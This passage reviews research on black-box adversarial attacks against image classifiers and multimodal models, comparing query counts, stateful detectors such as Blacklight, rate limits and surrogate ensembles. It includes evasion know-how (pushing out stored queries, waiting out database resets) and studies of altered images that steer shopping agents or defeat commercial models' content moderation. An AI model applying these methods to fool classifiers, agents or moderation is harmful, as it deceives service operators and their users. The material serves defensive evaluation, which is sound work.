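Blacklight bases its decision on the closest earlier query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, argue that this ignores most of the evidence. An attacker can keep each query just different enough from the others to stay below the threshold, but the queries as a group will still be unusually similar.

Their detector arranges the queries in a graph. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided the two are more alike than ordinary images usually are, and gives the link a weight equal to the share of hashes they have in common. An attack gradually forms a tree, with a cluster of variations around the current image, then a step to a new image with its own cluster. Ordinary queries mostly stay unconnected. Each connected group $G$ gets an anomaly score, the sum of its link weights:

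$$\text{score}(G) = \sum_{e \in G} w_e$$

Suppose an attacker submits 20 images, each after the first sharing 40% of its hashes with its closest predecessor. A detector that requires more than half would flag none of them. But adding up the 19 links gives a score of 7.6, while two ordinary photographs that happen to share 40% of their hashes score only 0.4. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then checks whether each group's shape looks like an attack. The network helps protect honest users from false alarms, which rose to 5.29% on average without it in tests with HopSkipJump.

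Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on four datasets, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic:

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | Flagged queries that were attacks | False alarms | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 77% | 0.77% | 5.1 |
| Query provenance analysis | 96% | 98% | 0.04% | 20.2 |

They also report that a strong adaptive attack, which adjusts its queries to avoid detection, succeeded 4.08% of the time against their detector and 77.63% against Blacklight. But their detector raises the alarm later, because its network evaluates only groups of more than 15 queries. None of the six attacks used surrogates, and all normally need well over a hundred queries.

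Blacklight did much worse here than in its developers' tests. On ImageNet it flagged 5% of SurFree's queries and 3% of the Boundary Attack's, compared with 97.6% and 95.1% in the earlier table. Both attacks were untargeted this time, so how many queries Blacklight flags may depend heavily on the attack's setup.

The two groups also report different false-alarm rates on video, where even legitimate queries can be almost identical. On frames from the YouTube Faces video dataset, Li, Shan and colleagues measured a rate of 1.74% for Blacklight, while Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 31.68% for Blacklight and 0.23% for their own detector. Li, Shan and colleagues had removed 33,227 exact duplicates, but counting all of them as false alarms would raise their rate to only about 7%, so the gap must have another cause. A service that receives many similar images, such as the CCTV stills mentioned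 in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

### Why not simply limit the number of queries

In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google Cloud Vision allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the Boundary Attack could make its 14,720 queries in about eight minutes. A limit strict enough to stop the attack would also block many paying customers, and the attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

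Stateful detection restricts near-copies, not the number of different photographs a customer can submit. An attacker who wants to test many versions of one photograph therefore has to wait. Blacklight clears its database regularly, perhaps once a day, to save storage. In a CIFAR-10 test, Li, Shan and colleagues had the attacker stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset. The fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day. This limits the attacker to about one useful query per photograph per day, across all accounts, so an attack that needs only three queries would take about three days.

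Detection can also make an attack expensive. If the service stores each user's last 10,000 queries, an attacker can avoid an alarm by sending enough unrelated images to push out the old queries. Chen and colleagues estimated that the least conspicuous of their stronger attacks, which would otherwise have triggered 97 alarms, would then cost about $1,500 per adversarial image at Google's prices. Without the detector, the cheapest attack they tried would have cost about $20. Storing the queries would cost the service less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

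### Attacks left to other defenses

Supporters of stateful detection do not expect it to stop attacks that use surrogates alone. Chen and colleagues exclude these attacks by definition, and Li, Shan and colleagues list them as a limitation. Both groups propose adding ensemble adversarial training, which trains the victim on adversarial images made with several models. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that this training reduced the success rate of a targeted transfer attack from 18.8% to 1.0%, and of an untargeted version from 59.1% to 16.4%. But it also raised the model's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

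Li, Shan and colleagues combined Blacklight with a similar defense and reduced a surrogate attack's success rate to 0%, also on CIFAR-10. That attack used a single substitute model trained on the victim's outputs, and the transfer attacks in Chen and colleagues' test also used a single surrogate. An attacker with 20 good public models is much stronger. The ImageNet tests by Djilani and colleagues are more relevant to that case. In those tests, BASES still fooled an adversarially trained model on about one image in seven at the larger perturbation budget.

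## The view that published query counts overstate the threat

Some researchers doubt that the published query counts would hold outside the tests that produced them, though supporters of monitoring and their critics both largely accept the counts. An average of three queries was measured for an attacker with particular knowledge, working against particular models under a particular perturbation budget. *SoK*, a survey by Suya and colleagues, makes the fullest case for caution. It sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what each one assumes the attacker knows.

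### What the attacker has to know

The classification has four axes:

| Axis | What it asks | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive access | Can the attacker query the victim before submitting the final image? | No; yes |
| Feedback | What does the victim return? | Top label; scores for the top few labels; all scores |
| Data quality | How far does the attacker's data overlap with the victim's training data? | None; partial; complete |
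| Data quantity | Does the attacker start with enough data to train useful models? | No; yes |

An attacker who downloads models needs no data, but still benefits from the data their developers used to train them. Suya and colleagues therefore put such an attacker in the lowest category for data quantity, but judge data quality by the models' training data.

Under this scheme, BASES assumes interactive access, all of the victim's scores and complete overlap, which are the categories most generous to the attacker on three of the four axes. Its assumption is modest only on the fourth axis, quantity, because the surrogates are free to download.

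The feedback assumption is probably the least realistic for a commercial service. According to the survey, Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 categories, and Google's Cloud Vision chooses from tens of thousands of labels. A targeted weight search compares the target label's score after each pair of queries, so the attacker has nothing to compare if "primate" is not on the returned list. The survey's results for attacks without surrogates give an idea of how much full scores help. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best targeted attacks succeeded almost every time when they saw all the scores, while the best hard-label attack succeeded 20% of the time.

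The axes produce 24 combinations, because the type of feedback matters only if the attacker can query. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. In one of these, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice, the attacker has plenty of images from a different source than the victim's. Many real services return a few top scores, but they found only one attack designed for such a victim, published by Ilyas and colleagues in 2018. An average of three queries may not carry over to the 12 empty combinations, but the lack of published attacks isn't evidence that attacks would fail there, since hardly anyone had tried.

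### Comparisons between unequal attackers

A new attack can also look better than it is if the attacks it is compared with had fewer resources, such as surrogate models. *Diversity can be Transferred* (Tashiro et al., 2020) compared ODS-RGF, which estimates the victim's gradient from the same kind of random directions that GFCS uses as its fallback, with Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Both ran targeted attacks on 300 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 victim and a perturbation budget of about 13. ODS-RGF needed roughly half as many queries, but it had four surrogates and Square Attack had none.

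Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same advantage by adding a warm start, and called the result Hybrid-Square.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The plain combination needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did. Most of the saving must have come from images that transferred immediately. If the others had still taken 2,317 queries each, the attack would have had to succeed on the first query for about 95% of images to bring the average down to 117. The warm start probably made the remaining images easier too, so the actual share could have been lower.

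There is some doubt about the figure of 117 because the survey lists ResNet-50 among the surrogates for its transfer attacks, and the victim in Tashiro and colleagues' test was also a ResNet-50. If the researchers used the listed surrogates here, the attacker may have had a copy of the victim. But according to the survey, the setup follows Tashiro and colleagues, whose four surrogates did not include ResNet-50, so the description may just be incomplete.

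Comparing attacks run with different settings can mislead as much as comparing attackers with different knowledge. When Lord and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with one surrogate, P-RGF needed a median of 62 queries and the newer ODS-RGF needed 33. With ODS-RGF's default settings, P-RGF's median fell to 16, which made the older method more efficient, at least on this victim.

BASES does better under this kind of scrutiny. TREMBA had only four surrogates, but GFCS had the same 20 as BASES, and Cai and colleagues included their own warm-start comparison. They did not include the equal-weight baseline that *TransferBench* later used.

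Hybrid-Square only awkwardly supports the view that published query counts overstate the threat. It undermines the claim that ODS-RGF was the best method available because it is a much more efficient attack. A defender who relied on the published figure of 1,242 queries would have overestimated the number an attacker needed by a factor of ten.

### How much of the result is transfer

The average query count for BASES combines attacks that succeed on the first query with attacks that succeed only after a search. Cai and colleagues tested BASES on 100 images, with VGG-19 as the victim and 20 surrogates. The attack succeeded on the first query for 54% of the images, before the victim's answers had any influence, and by the fiftieth query for 96%.

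The median number of queries was therefore one. The typical success in this test was an ordinary transfer attack with a large ensemble. Calling it a three-query attack means averaging images that needed no search with images that needed several rounds. The main test on VGG-19, with 1,000 images, averaged 3.0 queries per success. If the same share of its successes came on the first query, the others took between five and six queries on average.

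But the search phase makes the attack much more of a threat. It turned about 42 of the 46 failures into successes, raising the success rate from 54% to 96%. Some of that gain may be due to the extra attempts rather than the victim's outputs.

The first image might also have done better with more computing. Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks against DenseNet-201 and measured success on both the surrogates and the victim. The images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but kept getting better at fooling the victim long afterward. The success rate of one attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% after the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. If the first BASES image could have improved in the same way, more than 54% of the attacks could have succeeded with a single query.

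Ensemble size matters for the same reason. Cai and colleagues repeated the VGG-19 test with 4 and 10 surrogates, and the attack worked better with more surrogates. The 54% starting point assumes 20 good ImageNet classifiers, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has only four.

### What an average leaves out

Query counts usually have a long tail, with many easy images and a few that take thousands of queries. In an extreme case, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) started the Sign Flip Attack, a hard-label method, from a transfer image against ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 16. This cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. The average therefore greatly overstates the queries needed for the easier half, and the median doesn't show how many the harder half needed.

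*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) recommends the median for such skewed data, which Lord and colleagues also report. Guo and colleagues warn that researchers can artificially lower a query count by accepting more failures or allowing a larger change to the image. Their own attack has a variant that tries only smooth, low-frequency patterns. Its median for untargeted attacks was 582 queries, but some attacks still had not succeeded after 60,000, whereas the unrestricted version always succeeded.

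Papers often leave failed attacks out of the average query count, which distorts it. In *Diversity can be Transferred*, ODS-RGF failed on seven of the 300 images, with a limit of 60,000 queries. Seven failures at the limit would by themselves add 1,400 queries to the average, so the published average of 1,242 cannot include them in full. Including them raises it to about 2,600, which puts ODS-RGF behind Square Attack, at 2,317, instead of ahead of it.

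*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports its main results for successful attacks only, then recalculates them in a supplement with every failure set to the limit of 10,000 queries. But any such limit is arbitrary. Counting failures at each attack's own limit on VGG-19 gives BASES an average of about 5 queries, TREMBA 136 and GFCS 145, almost the same ratios as before. However, BASES had a limit of 50 queries, while the other two had 500. If its failures also count as 500, its average rises to 23, and its lead shrinks from roughly thirtyfold to sixfold. That is probably too harsh on BASES, since some of its failed attacks might have succeeded with more queries.

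The share of attacks that succeed within a given number of queries is more useful for setting a rate limit than any average. In the VGG-19 test, a limit of one query lets 54% of the attacks through, and a limit of 50 lets 96% through.

Even success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a success. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) separates three requirements: the victim gets the label wrong, the attack stays within a query limit, and the change stays within a perturbation budget. Papers differ in which of these they enforce. Square Attack's published success rate on Inception-v3 is 92.2% and another attack, ZO-ADMM, has a published rate of 100%, but readers can't tell from these rates alone which attack is stronger.

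### Tests in which almost everything works

Some low query counts are due more to an easy test than to a strong attack. When Suya and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of the images with its first query, which contains only random noise and uses no surrogate or feedback. An untargeted attack with a median of a few queries should therefore be compared with noise of the same strength, but most papers on hybrid attacks compare it only with other attacks. This objection applies much less to the targeted BASES results, because noise rarely produces one chosen label out of 1,000.

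The survey recommends testing with targeted attacks, smaller perturbation budgets and adversarially trained victims, partly because attacks that look equally good in easy tests often differ in hard ones. Halving the budget to 8 lowered the success rate of some untargeted transfer attacks to below 60%. Djilani and colleagues also criticize the use of large budgets and undefended victims, and argue that earlier results can mislead people about deployed systems. For example, the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.4% to 2.2% against a defense from 2020.

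A low query count also doesn't measure whether an image will still fool the classifier after later processing. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, made images of cats that a classifier labeled as dogs, then saved them as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads. They counted an image as surviving if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label barely dropped. Square Attack needed relatively few queries, but it failed on 13 of 150 images, and only 15% of its images survived compression. Only 2% survived for SimBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues.

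None of these attacks searched over surrogate weights. Compression is also less of a problem when the attacker queries the same service that will receive the final image. If that service compresses every upload in the same way, its answers already reflect the effect of compression, and the attacker can keep searching until an image works despite it. The objection applies mainly to attackers who develop an image on one system and use it on another.

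### Computing time

The computing time that BASES needs before each query depends on the size of the ensemble. Cai and colleagues measured the time per query for three ensemble sizes, from which the cost of a typical attack and of one that uses all 50 queries follows:

| Surrogates | Time per query | 3 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 7 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 9.6 seconds | 29 seconds | 8 minutes |
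| 20 | 18 seconds | 54 seconds | 15 minutes |

Suya and colleagues want researchers to report local running time alongside query counts, because the ranking of attacks can depend on whether the attacker needs to save queries or time. On Inception-v3, they compared a hard-label attack using Bayesian optimization, which chooses each query carefully but slowly, with RayS, a hard-label attack that runs quickly. Bayesian optimization succeeded more often when queries were scarce, but RayS succeeded more often when both attacks had the same amount of time.

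For weight search, running time is the weakest reason to think that query counts overstate the threat. An attacker who wants to get one picture past a filter can easily wait 15 minutes. Slow queries may even help, since they look less like an automated attack. At about five queries per image, counting failures, altering 1,000 images one after another with 20 surrogates would take roughly a day on the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used. That is a real burden for someone who needs millions of images or has to alter live video as the camera records it, but it matters little to a patient attacker with a few targets.

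## How closely the surrogates must resemble the victim

All three views accept that an attack works better when the surrogates resemble the victim, but they disagree about how much resemblance it needs. If any two networks that classify photographs are similar enough, an attacker can always download a suitable surrogate, and a few queries will usually suffice. But if the surrogates must share the victim's design or training data, the published query counts are those of an unusually well-equipped attacker. Closer surrogates also make monitoring harder, because more attacks succeed on the first query, when a detector has no earlier queries to compare it with.

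### Relatives in the BASES ensemble

In Cai and colleagues' main BASES experiment, the 20 surrogates included at least one model from the same architecture family as each victim. Models within each of these families share a basic design and differ mainly in size. The ensemble included VGG-13 and VGG-16 when the victim was VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 when it was DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 when it was ResNeXt-50. The victims and surrogates were also trained on the same data.

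Family membership doesn't fully explain these results. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 each had two relatives in the ensemble, yet the equal-weight image worked much less often on VGG-19. One possible reason is that most of the surrogates, as well as DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, have shortcut connections that carry information past some of their layers, while VGG networks don't.

To test whether the attack needs surrogates from the victim's family, one could replace VGG-13 and VGG-16 with unrelated networks, keeping the ensemble at 20 models, and then attack VGG-19. If the success rate held up both on the first query and after 50 queries, having surrogates from the same family would matter little. If only the first-query rate fell, the search over ensemble weights would be compensating for the missing VGG models. If both fell, the main results would depend on the attacker having models from the victim's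 family.

Cai and colleagues ran parts of such a test. On TinyImageNet, their surrogates were VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets. Attacks on DenseNet-121, which had three relatives in the ensemble, needed 1.5 queries on average, and attacks on two ResNeXt victims needed 2.0. The ensemble contained no ResNeXt, but these two victims still had close relatives in it, because a ResNeXt is a ResNet whose blocks split into parallel branches, and the ensemble held five ResNets.

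The stop-sign tests on object detectors are more informative, because Cai and colleagues added the surrogates one at a time. With three surrogates, none of them a transformer, the attack hid the sign from Deformable DETR 95% of the time and took 5.4 queries on average. Adding a fourth surrogate, DETR, the model on which Deformable DETR builds, raised the success rate to 97% and cut the average to 2.1 queries. It also cut the average from 3.9 to 2.2 queries for RetinaNet and from 2.8 to 2.2 for RepPoints, neither of which is a transformer. DETR thus helped against all three victims, but most against the one built on it.

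However, the stop-sign attack only had to hide an object, and the Google Cloud Vision attack only had to displace the top label. None of these experiments shows how well a targeted weight search would perform against a classifier that is truly unrelated to the surrogates.

### Transfer between families

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared model families more systematically, although its attacks were mostly untargeted and used no feedback from the victim. It tested ensembles of four models from the same family, plus a mixed ensemble with one model from each of four families. Two of its victims, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, were also victims in the BASES tests. The table leaves out the two cases in which the victim was also one of the surrogates. Dual path networks (DPNs) combine features of ResNets and DenseNets.

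| Four surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 94.8% | 98.2% | 51.2% |
| VGGs | – | 93.5% | 45.4% |
| DenseNets | 92.7% | – | 58.3% |
| DPNs | 84.8% | 94.6% | 55.0% |
| One of each | 98.1% | 98.4% | 59.2% |

Against DenseNet-121, an ensemble of four ResNets did as well as the mixed ensemble, which contained a DenseNet. Including a model from the victim's family helped more against VGG-19, where the mixed ensemble was 3 to 13 percentage points ahead of the ensembles without a VGG. The gap between the convolutional networks and the transformer is by far the largest. A model's broad type seems to matter much more than its family, at least in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. But untargeted attacks on ordinary convolutional networks nearly always work, so family could make a larger difference in targeted attacks.

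Using more surrogates can partly make up for having none with an architecture similar to the victim's. With 20 convolutional surrogates and a standard momentum attack, Yang and colleagues fooled two transformers, ViT-B on 85.5% of images and Swin-B on 87.4%. The attack also fooled Inception-v4 on 99.3% of images, although none of the surrogates was an Inception network.

Computing 20 gradients at every step is slow, so Yang and colleagues proposed randomly drawing four of the 20 surrogates at each of the attack's ten steps. If the draws are independent, about 18 of the 20 contribute to the finished image, with the same amount of computation as an ordinary ensemble of four. The success rate on ViT-B rose from 54.7% with a fixed set of four to 77.3% with random draws. Across eight attack methods and eight victims, the average gain was 8.5 percentage points.

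Randomly drawing surrogates for each image would also speed up BASES. But its weight search compares two images made with almost identical weights. If each image also came from a different draw of surrogates, the attacker could not tell whether the weights or the draw had lowered the victim's loss.

### Training can matter more than architecture

Two networks with the same architecture can respond very differently to an attack if their training differed. Suya and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Images made on three normally trained surrogates fooled it only 10.1% of the time, even though any wrong label counted as a success. With two adversarially trained surrogates instead, the rate rose to 40.7%. The images that failed also became better starting points for a query attack. Starting AutoZOOM from them saved 20.5% of queries, up from 3.8% with the normally trained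 surrogates.

Against an ordinary victim, the same change of surrogates had the opposite effect, lowering targeted success from 63.6% to 18.4%. The victim was a DenseNet, as was one of the two adversarially trained surrogates. The three ordinary surrogates worked far better even though they were small networks of a much older design, so in this test, at least, similar training mattered more than similar architecture.

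The adversarially trained surrogates were also much larger than the ordinary ones, so training was not the only difference. But Suya and colleagues tried larger ordinary surrogates and found them only slightly better, which suggests that size had only a small effect.

Yang and colleagues found similar results in a targeted test on ImageNet. Their surrogates included ordinary versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, and two of the victims were adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. The conventional ensemble attack produced the target label on these victims 34.3% and 28.3% of the time, compared with 79% to 86% on the surrogates. Drawing surrogates at random raised the two rates to 51.5% and 43.5%. Any attack does better on models whose gradients it uses, so the difference in training doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, even the stronger attack failed on about half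 of the images, although the surrogates included the victims' own architectures.

### When the attacker does not know the victim's training

An attacker usually can't tell how the victim was trained, and mixing different kinds of surrogate in one ensemble didn't solve this problem for Suya and colleagues. They tried all 31 combinations of three ordinary and two adversarially trained surrogates, and none did well against both ordinary and adversarially trained victims. The full set of five succeeded 63.5% of the time against the ordinary victim and 9.5% of the time against the adversarially trained one, almost the same as the three ordinary surrogates alone.

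They suspect this happens because the ordinary models are easier to fool. PGD can lower the combined loss fastest by fooling those models, so the adversarially trained surrogates have little influence on the image. This resembles the problem with object detectors, where YOLOv3's large loss outweighed Faster R-CNN's.

Weight search could correct the imbalance even if the attacker doesn't know how the victim was trained. Suppose the attacker raises the weight of an adversarially trained surrogate. If the victim is also adversarially trained, its loss should fall, and the attacker keeps the new weights. If the victim is an ordinary model, its loss should rise, and the attacker lowers that surrogate's weight instead. After several updates, the ensemble would give more weight to surrogates trained like the victim.

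This is only an inference, because Suya and colleagues gave all their surrogates equal weight, and the 20 surrogates in BASES were all ordinary models. Suya and colleagues wondered whether an attacker could force PGD to concentrate on the adversarially trained models in a mixed ensemble, but left the question open.

The step size would also have to be larger. Cai and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average weight, which would be 0.02 for five surrogates. The two adversarially trained surrogates would start with 40% of the total weight. Even if every update favored them, their share would take about 80 queries to pass 80%, and BASES allows only 50.

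A simpler approach needs only two queries. The attacker makes one adversarial version of the image on the ordinary surrogates and another on the adversarially trained ones, then submits both. Based on the success rates Suya and colleagues measured, this would work on at least 63.6% of images against the ordinary victim and 40.7% against the adversarially trained one. It would not require the victim's scores. Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker with many images try several ensembles on the first few and use the most successful one for the rest.

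All of these approaches require at least one suitable surrogate, which BASES lacked when Djilani and colleagues ran it against an adversarially trained victim.

### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

*Defense That Attacks*, a December 2025 study, suggests that adversarially trained surrogates can also work on ordinarily trained victims, so an attacker may not always need both kinds of surrogate. The study compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same ImageNet architectures. The researchers made untargeted adversarial images on four small surrogates, one at a time, and tested them on eight larger victims, using both versions of every model. The table shows how often the victims still gave the correct label, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

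| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of victim. The difference was greatest on adversarially trained victims. These correctly labeled only about 59% to 69% of the photographs even without an attack, so images from ordinary surrogates had a limited effect on them, but they mislabeled almost seven in eight images from adversarially trained surrogates.

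The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same features. They highlighted the pixels that most influenced each model's answer. On a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feathers and patches of background. If many adversarially trained models depend on the same parts of an animal, a change that disrupts those parts should fool many of them. The ostrich is only an illustration, so it doesn't establish the cause.

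Architecture still mattered for ordinary surrogates. For example, images made on DenseNet-121 transferred well to DenseNet-201, and those made on a small vision transformer transferred well to a larger one.

The results for ordinary victims contradict those of Suya and colleagues, who found adversarially trained surrogates much worse than ordinary ones. This may be because Suya and colleagues required the victim to output a chosen label, while *Defense That Attacks* counted any wrong label as a success. The strength of the adversarial training may also matter. The ImageNet models had trained against changes of at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, but the attack allowed changes of 16. Mild adversarial training may make a model's features more general while keeping the model similar enough to ordinary ones to be a good surrogate for them.

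These findings are a reason to include adversarially trained models in the ensemble for weight search. Adding them would better test whether the attack can adapt to an unfamiliar victim than adding more ordinary ImageNet classifiers would. It would also make the attack harder to stop with adversarial training alone, which has so far been tested mostly against ensembles of ordinary surrogates.

### Proprietary multimodal models

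Commercial models that take both images and text are a harder test of resemblance, because their owners keep the architecture and training data secret. Two 2026 studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about them. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) attacked computer-use agents, which operate a web browser by looking at screenshots. They slightly altered a product's picture so that an agent shopping for a customer would choose that product over four others. Pictures made using an ensemble of three open models barely worked on two proprietary models, which chose the product at rates within a few percentage points of those for unaltered pictures.

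*One Attack to Fool Them All*, by contrast, reports an average success rate of 81.4% on six commercial models, using three versions of CLIP as surrogates. The average over all ten commercial models in the study was 77.1%. The attacker alters a photograph to make the model describe it as if it were another picture the attacker has chosen.

The two attacks differ in almost every respect:

| | Seip and Hein | *One Attack to Fool Them All* |
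|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Three open vision-language models | Three CLIP models |
| Perturbation budget | 8 | 16 |
| Altered area | One product picture on a web page | The whole image |
| Success | The agent chooses the product | The description resembles that of the target picture |
| Proprietary victims | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and others |

The perturbation budget explains part of the gap. When *One Attack to Fool Them All* halved its budget to 8, average success on the six models fell to 47.7%. That is still far above zero, so something else must also matter.

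The choice of surrogates doesn't seem to fully explain the results either. Seip and Hein also tested an older attack based on CLIP, this time on open models. The agents chose the altered product 19.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for unaltered pictures. The shopping task is probably harder for an attacker than a description task. The altered picture fills only a small part of the screen, its position varies, and the agent has to prefer it to four real alternatives, which a description task doesn't require.

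The attacks also exploit different properties of the surrogates. Seip and Hein's method makes the surrogate's language component attend more to the product picture, and those attention patterns may be specific to one model. The CLIP attack instead makes the altered photograph resemble the target picture in the surrogates' internal representations, which commercial models may share to some extent. To check this, the researchers compared how the surrogates and two open vision-language models, used as victims, represented the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The closest match was often slightly before the final layer, so their attack uses several late layers, not just the last.

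An earlier attack, M-Attack, used the same three CLIP models and averaged 39.7% on the six commercial models, about half as much as the new attack. Transfer therefore depends on the attack method as well as on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim.

The 81.4% figure depends on an automatic judge, which counted an attack as successful if it scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. A more concrete test, on content moderation, showed that the attack did more than change the wording of a caption. GPT-5.5 recognized 76.3% of unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% afterward, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

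Seip and Hein's tests on open models show how much it can help to have a surrogate very closely related to the victim. Companies often build a product by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further on their own data. Pictures altered using the open model Qwen3-VL worked almost equally well on two of its fine-tuned versions. On a third, Cosmos-Reason2, success fell from 94.4% to 57.8% when the agent explained its reasoning and from 80.8% to 35.0% when it only gave an action. Both lower rates were still well above the roughly 20% for unaltered pictures. An attacker who guesses which open model a company started from may have a surrogate much closer to the victim than any public ImageNet model was to VGG-19.

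Neither study used feedback from the victim to make its images, so neither tests weight search on a proprietary model. The attack failed in the shopping task, but a few queries might have led to a better mix of surrogates. The high success rate in the description task shows that an attacker may not need feedback, but not how much feedback would improve the attack.

### A test that would settle the question

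In their survey of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues say that a victim resembles real commercial services most closely when its training data doesn't overlap with the attacker's. They report that going from high overlap to none can greatly weaken an attack. Surrogates trained on other data may still capture some general content of an image, but they report no results for weight search without overlap.

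The decisive experiment would run a targeted weight search on victims trained on private photographs, with architectures absent from the ensemble and, in some cases, adversarial training. Changing the data, architecture and training method separately would show which kind of resemblance the attack needs. The victims should at first use the same categories as the surrogates. Otherwise the attacker also has to work out which surrogate label corresponds to the target, and the attack could fail because the labels match poorly.

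Each search would also need to be compared with the same number of attempts using random weights. If weight search succeeded on unfamiliar victims within a few dozen queries and random weights did not, the victim's answers would be making up for the lack of a close surrogate. If both succeeded equally often, the attacker would need several attempts but no feedback to choose the weights. If both mostly failed, the three-query average would apply only to victims that closely resemble public models.

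## Whether limits and detectors act before the attack succeeds

The better the surrogates match the victim, the sooner an attack succeeds and the less time a service has to respond. The service can stop the attack only if the attacker reaches a rate limit or triggers a detector before the victim returns the label the attacker wants. Against ordinary ImageNet classifiers, weight search often needs only one to three queries to get that label.

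### What a daily limit would do

Suppose a service allows each account 100 queries a day. The table shows how this limit would affect three targeted attacks. For comparison, it includes Google Cloud Vision's real quota of 1,800 images a minute for labeling. The query counts are averages from ImageNet tests. Cai and colleagues measured BASES and GFCS on VGG-19, and Suya and colleagues measured NES.

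| Attack | Queries per success | At 100 queries a day | At 1,800 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 3 | 33 successes a day | One success every 0.1 seconds |
| GFCS | 101 | About one success a day | One success every 3.4 seconds |
| NES | 18,797 | One success every 188 days | One success every 10 minutes |

The daily limit effectively stops NES, slows GFCS to about one altered image a day, and hardly affects BASES. If we assume that each failed attack uses all the queries its method allows, BASES succeeds about 20 times a day and GFCS once every 1.6 days.

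Even NES becomes practical for an attacker with enough accounts. The attack would take 188 days with one account but about two days with 100. Google Cloud applies its quotas to each project separately, so using up one project's quota doesn't affect the others.

Google's quota is also about 26,000 times looser than the limit in this example. Google says the quota is meant to ensure fairness between customers and avoid spikes in load, and customers can ask for a higher one. None of the three attacks would come close to using it up for long. A BASES attacker with 20 surrogates and the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used could prepare only about three queries a minute, less than 0.2% of the quota.

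Price is no more of an obstacle. Google Cloud charges per image, but the first 1,000 each month are free, which is enough for more than 300 successful attacks with BASES or nine with GFCS. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists a related service at $4.50 per 1,000 images after its own free allowance. At that rate, a successful NES attack would cost about $80.

### One particular photograph or any photograph

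The figure of 33 successes a day is for an attacker who keeps searching until each image works. An attacker who doesn't care which images work can get more by not searching.

In the 100-image test on VGG-19, 54 images worked on the first query and 96 within 50 queries. Taking the average of 3.0 queries per success from the larger test, and 50 queries for each of the four failures, the whole attack uses about

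$$96 \times 3.0 + 4 \times 50 = 488$$

queries. The 100 first queries produce 54 successes, or one for every 1.9 queries. The other 388 go into searching and produce 42 more successes, or one for every 9.2 queries. If the attacker had spent all 488 queries on first tries with new photographs, about 264 would have worked instead of 96.

About half of the search queries went into the four images on which the attack never succeeded. An attacker who could recognize and skip those images would still need 4.6 search queries for each additional success. The pattern is the same on DenseNet-121, where 75.5% of first tries succeeded. First tries took 1.3 queries per success on that model, and the full attack took 2.1.

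Under the limit of 100 queries a day, an attacker who sent only the first image for each photograph would therefore get about 54 successes against VGG-19, while one who searched would get about 20. Seed ordering, which puts the most promising photographs first, could raise the 54. The advantage depends on good surrogates, though. If only 5% of first images worked, each success would take 20 queries on average, and a search that needed nine would be better.

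An attacker who needs a system to misread one particular scan can't switch to another image. For this attacker, the search is well worth the extra queries because it raises the chance of success from 54% to 96%. A seller trying to get a banned product past a marketplace's filter has more options, since they can take dozens of pictures of it and need only one to pass.

What a defender should count depends on the attacker. Halving the cap on an account's total queries halves the number of successes for an attacker who will accept success on any photograph. The cap does almost nothing against someone who needs to succeed on a single image, unless it is so low that ordinary customers would leave. Counting near-copies of the same photograph restricts repeated attempts on one image, but it doesn't affect first attempts, because each uses a new photograph.

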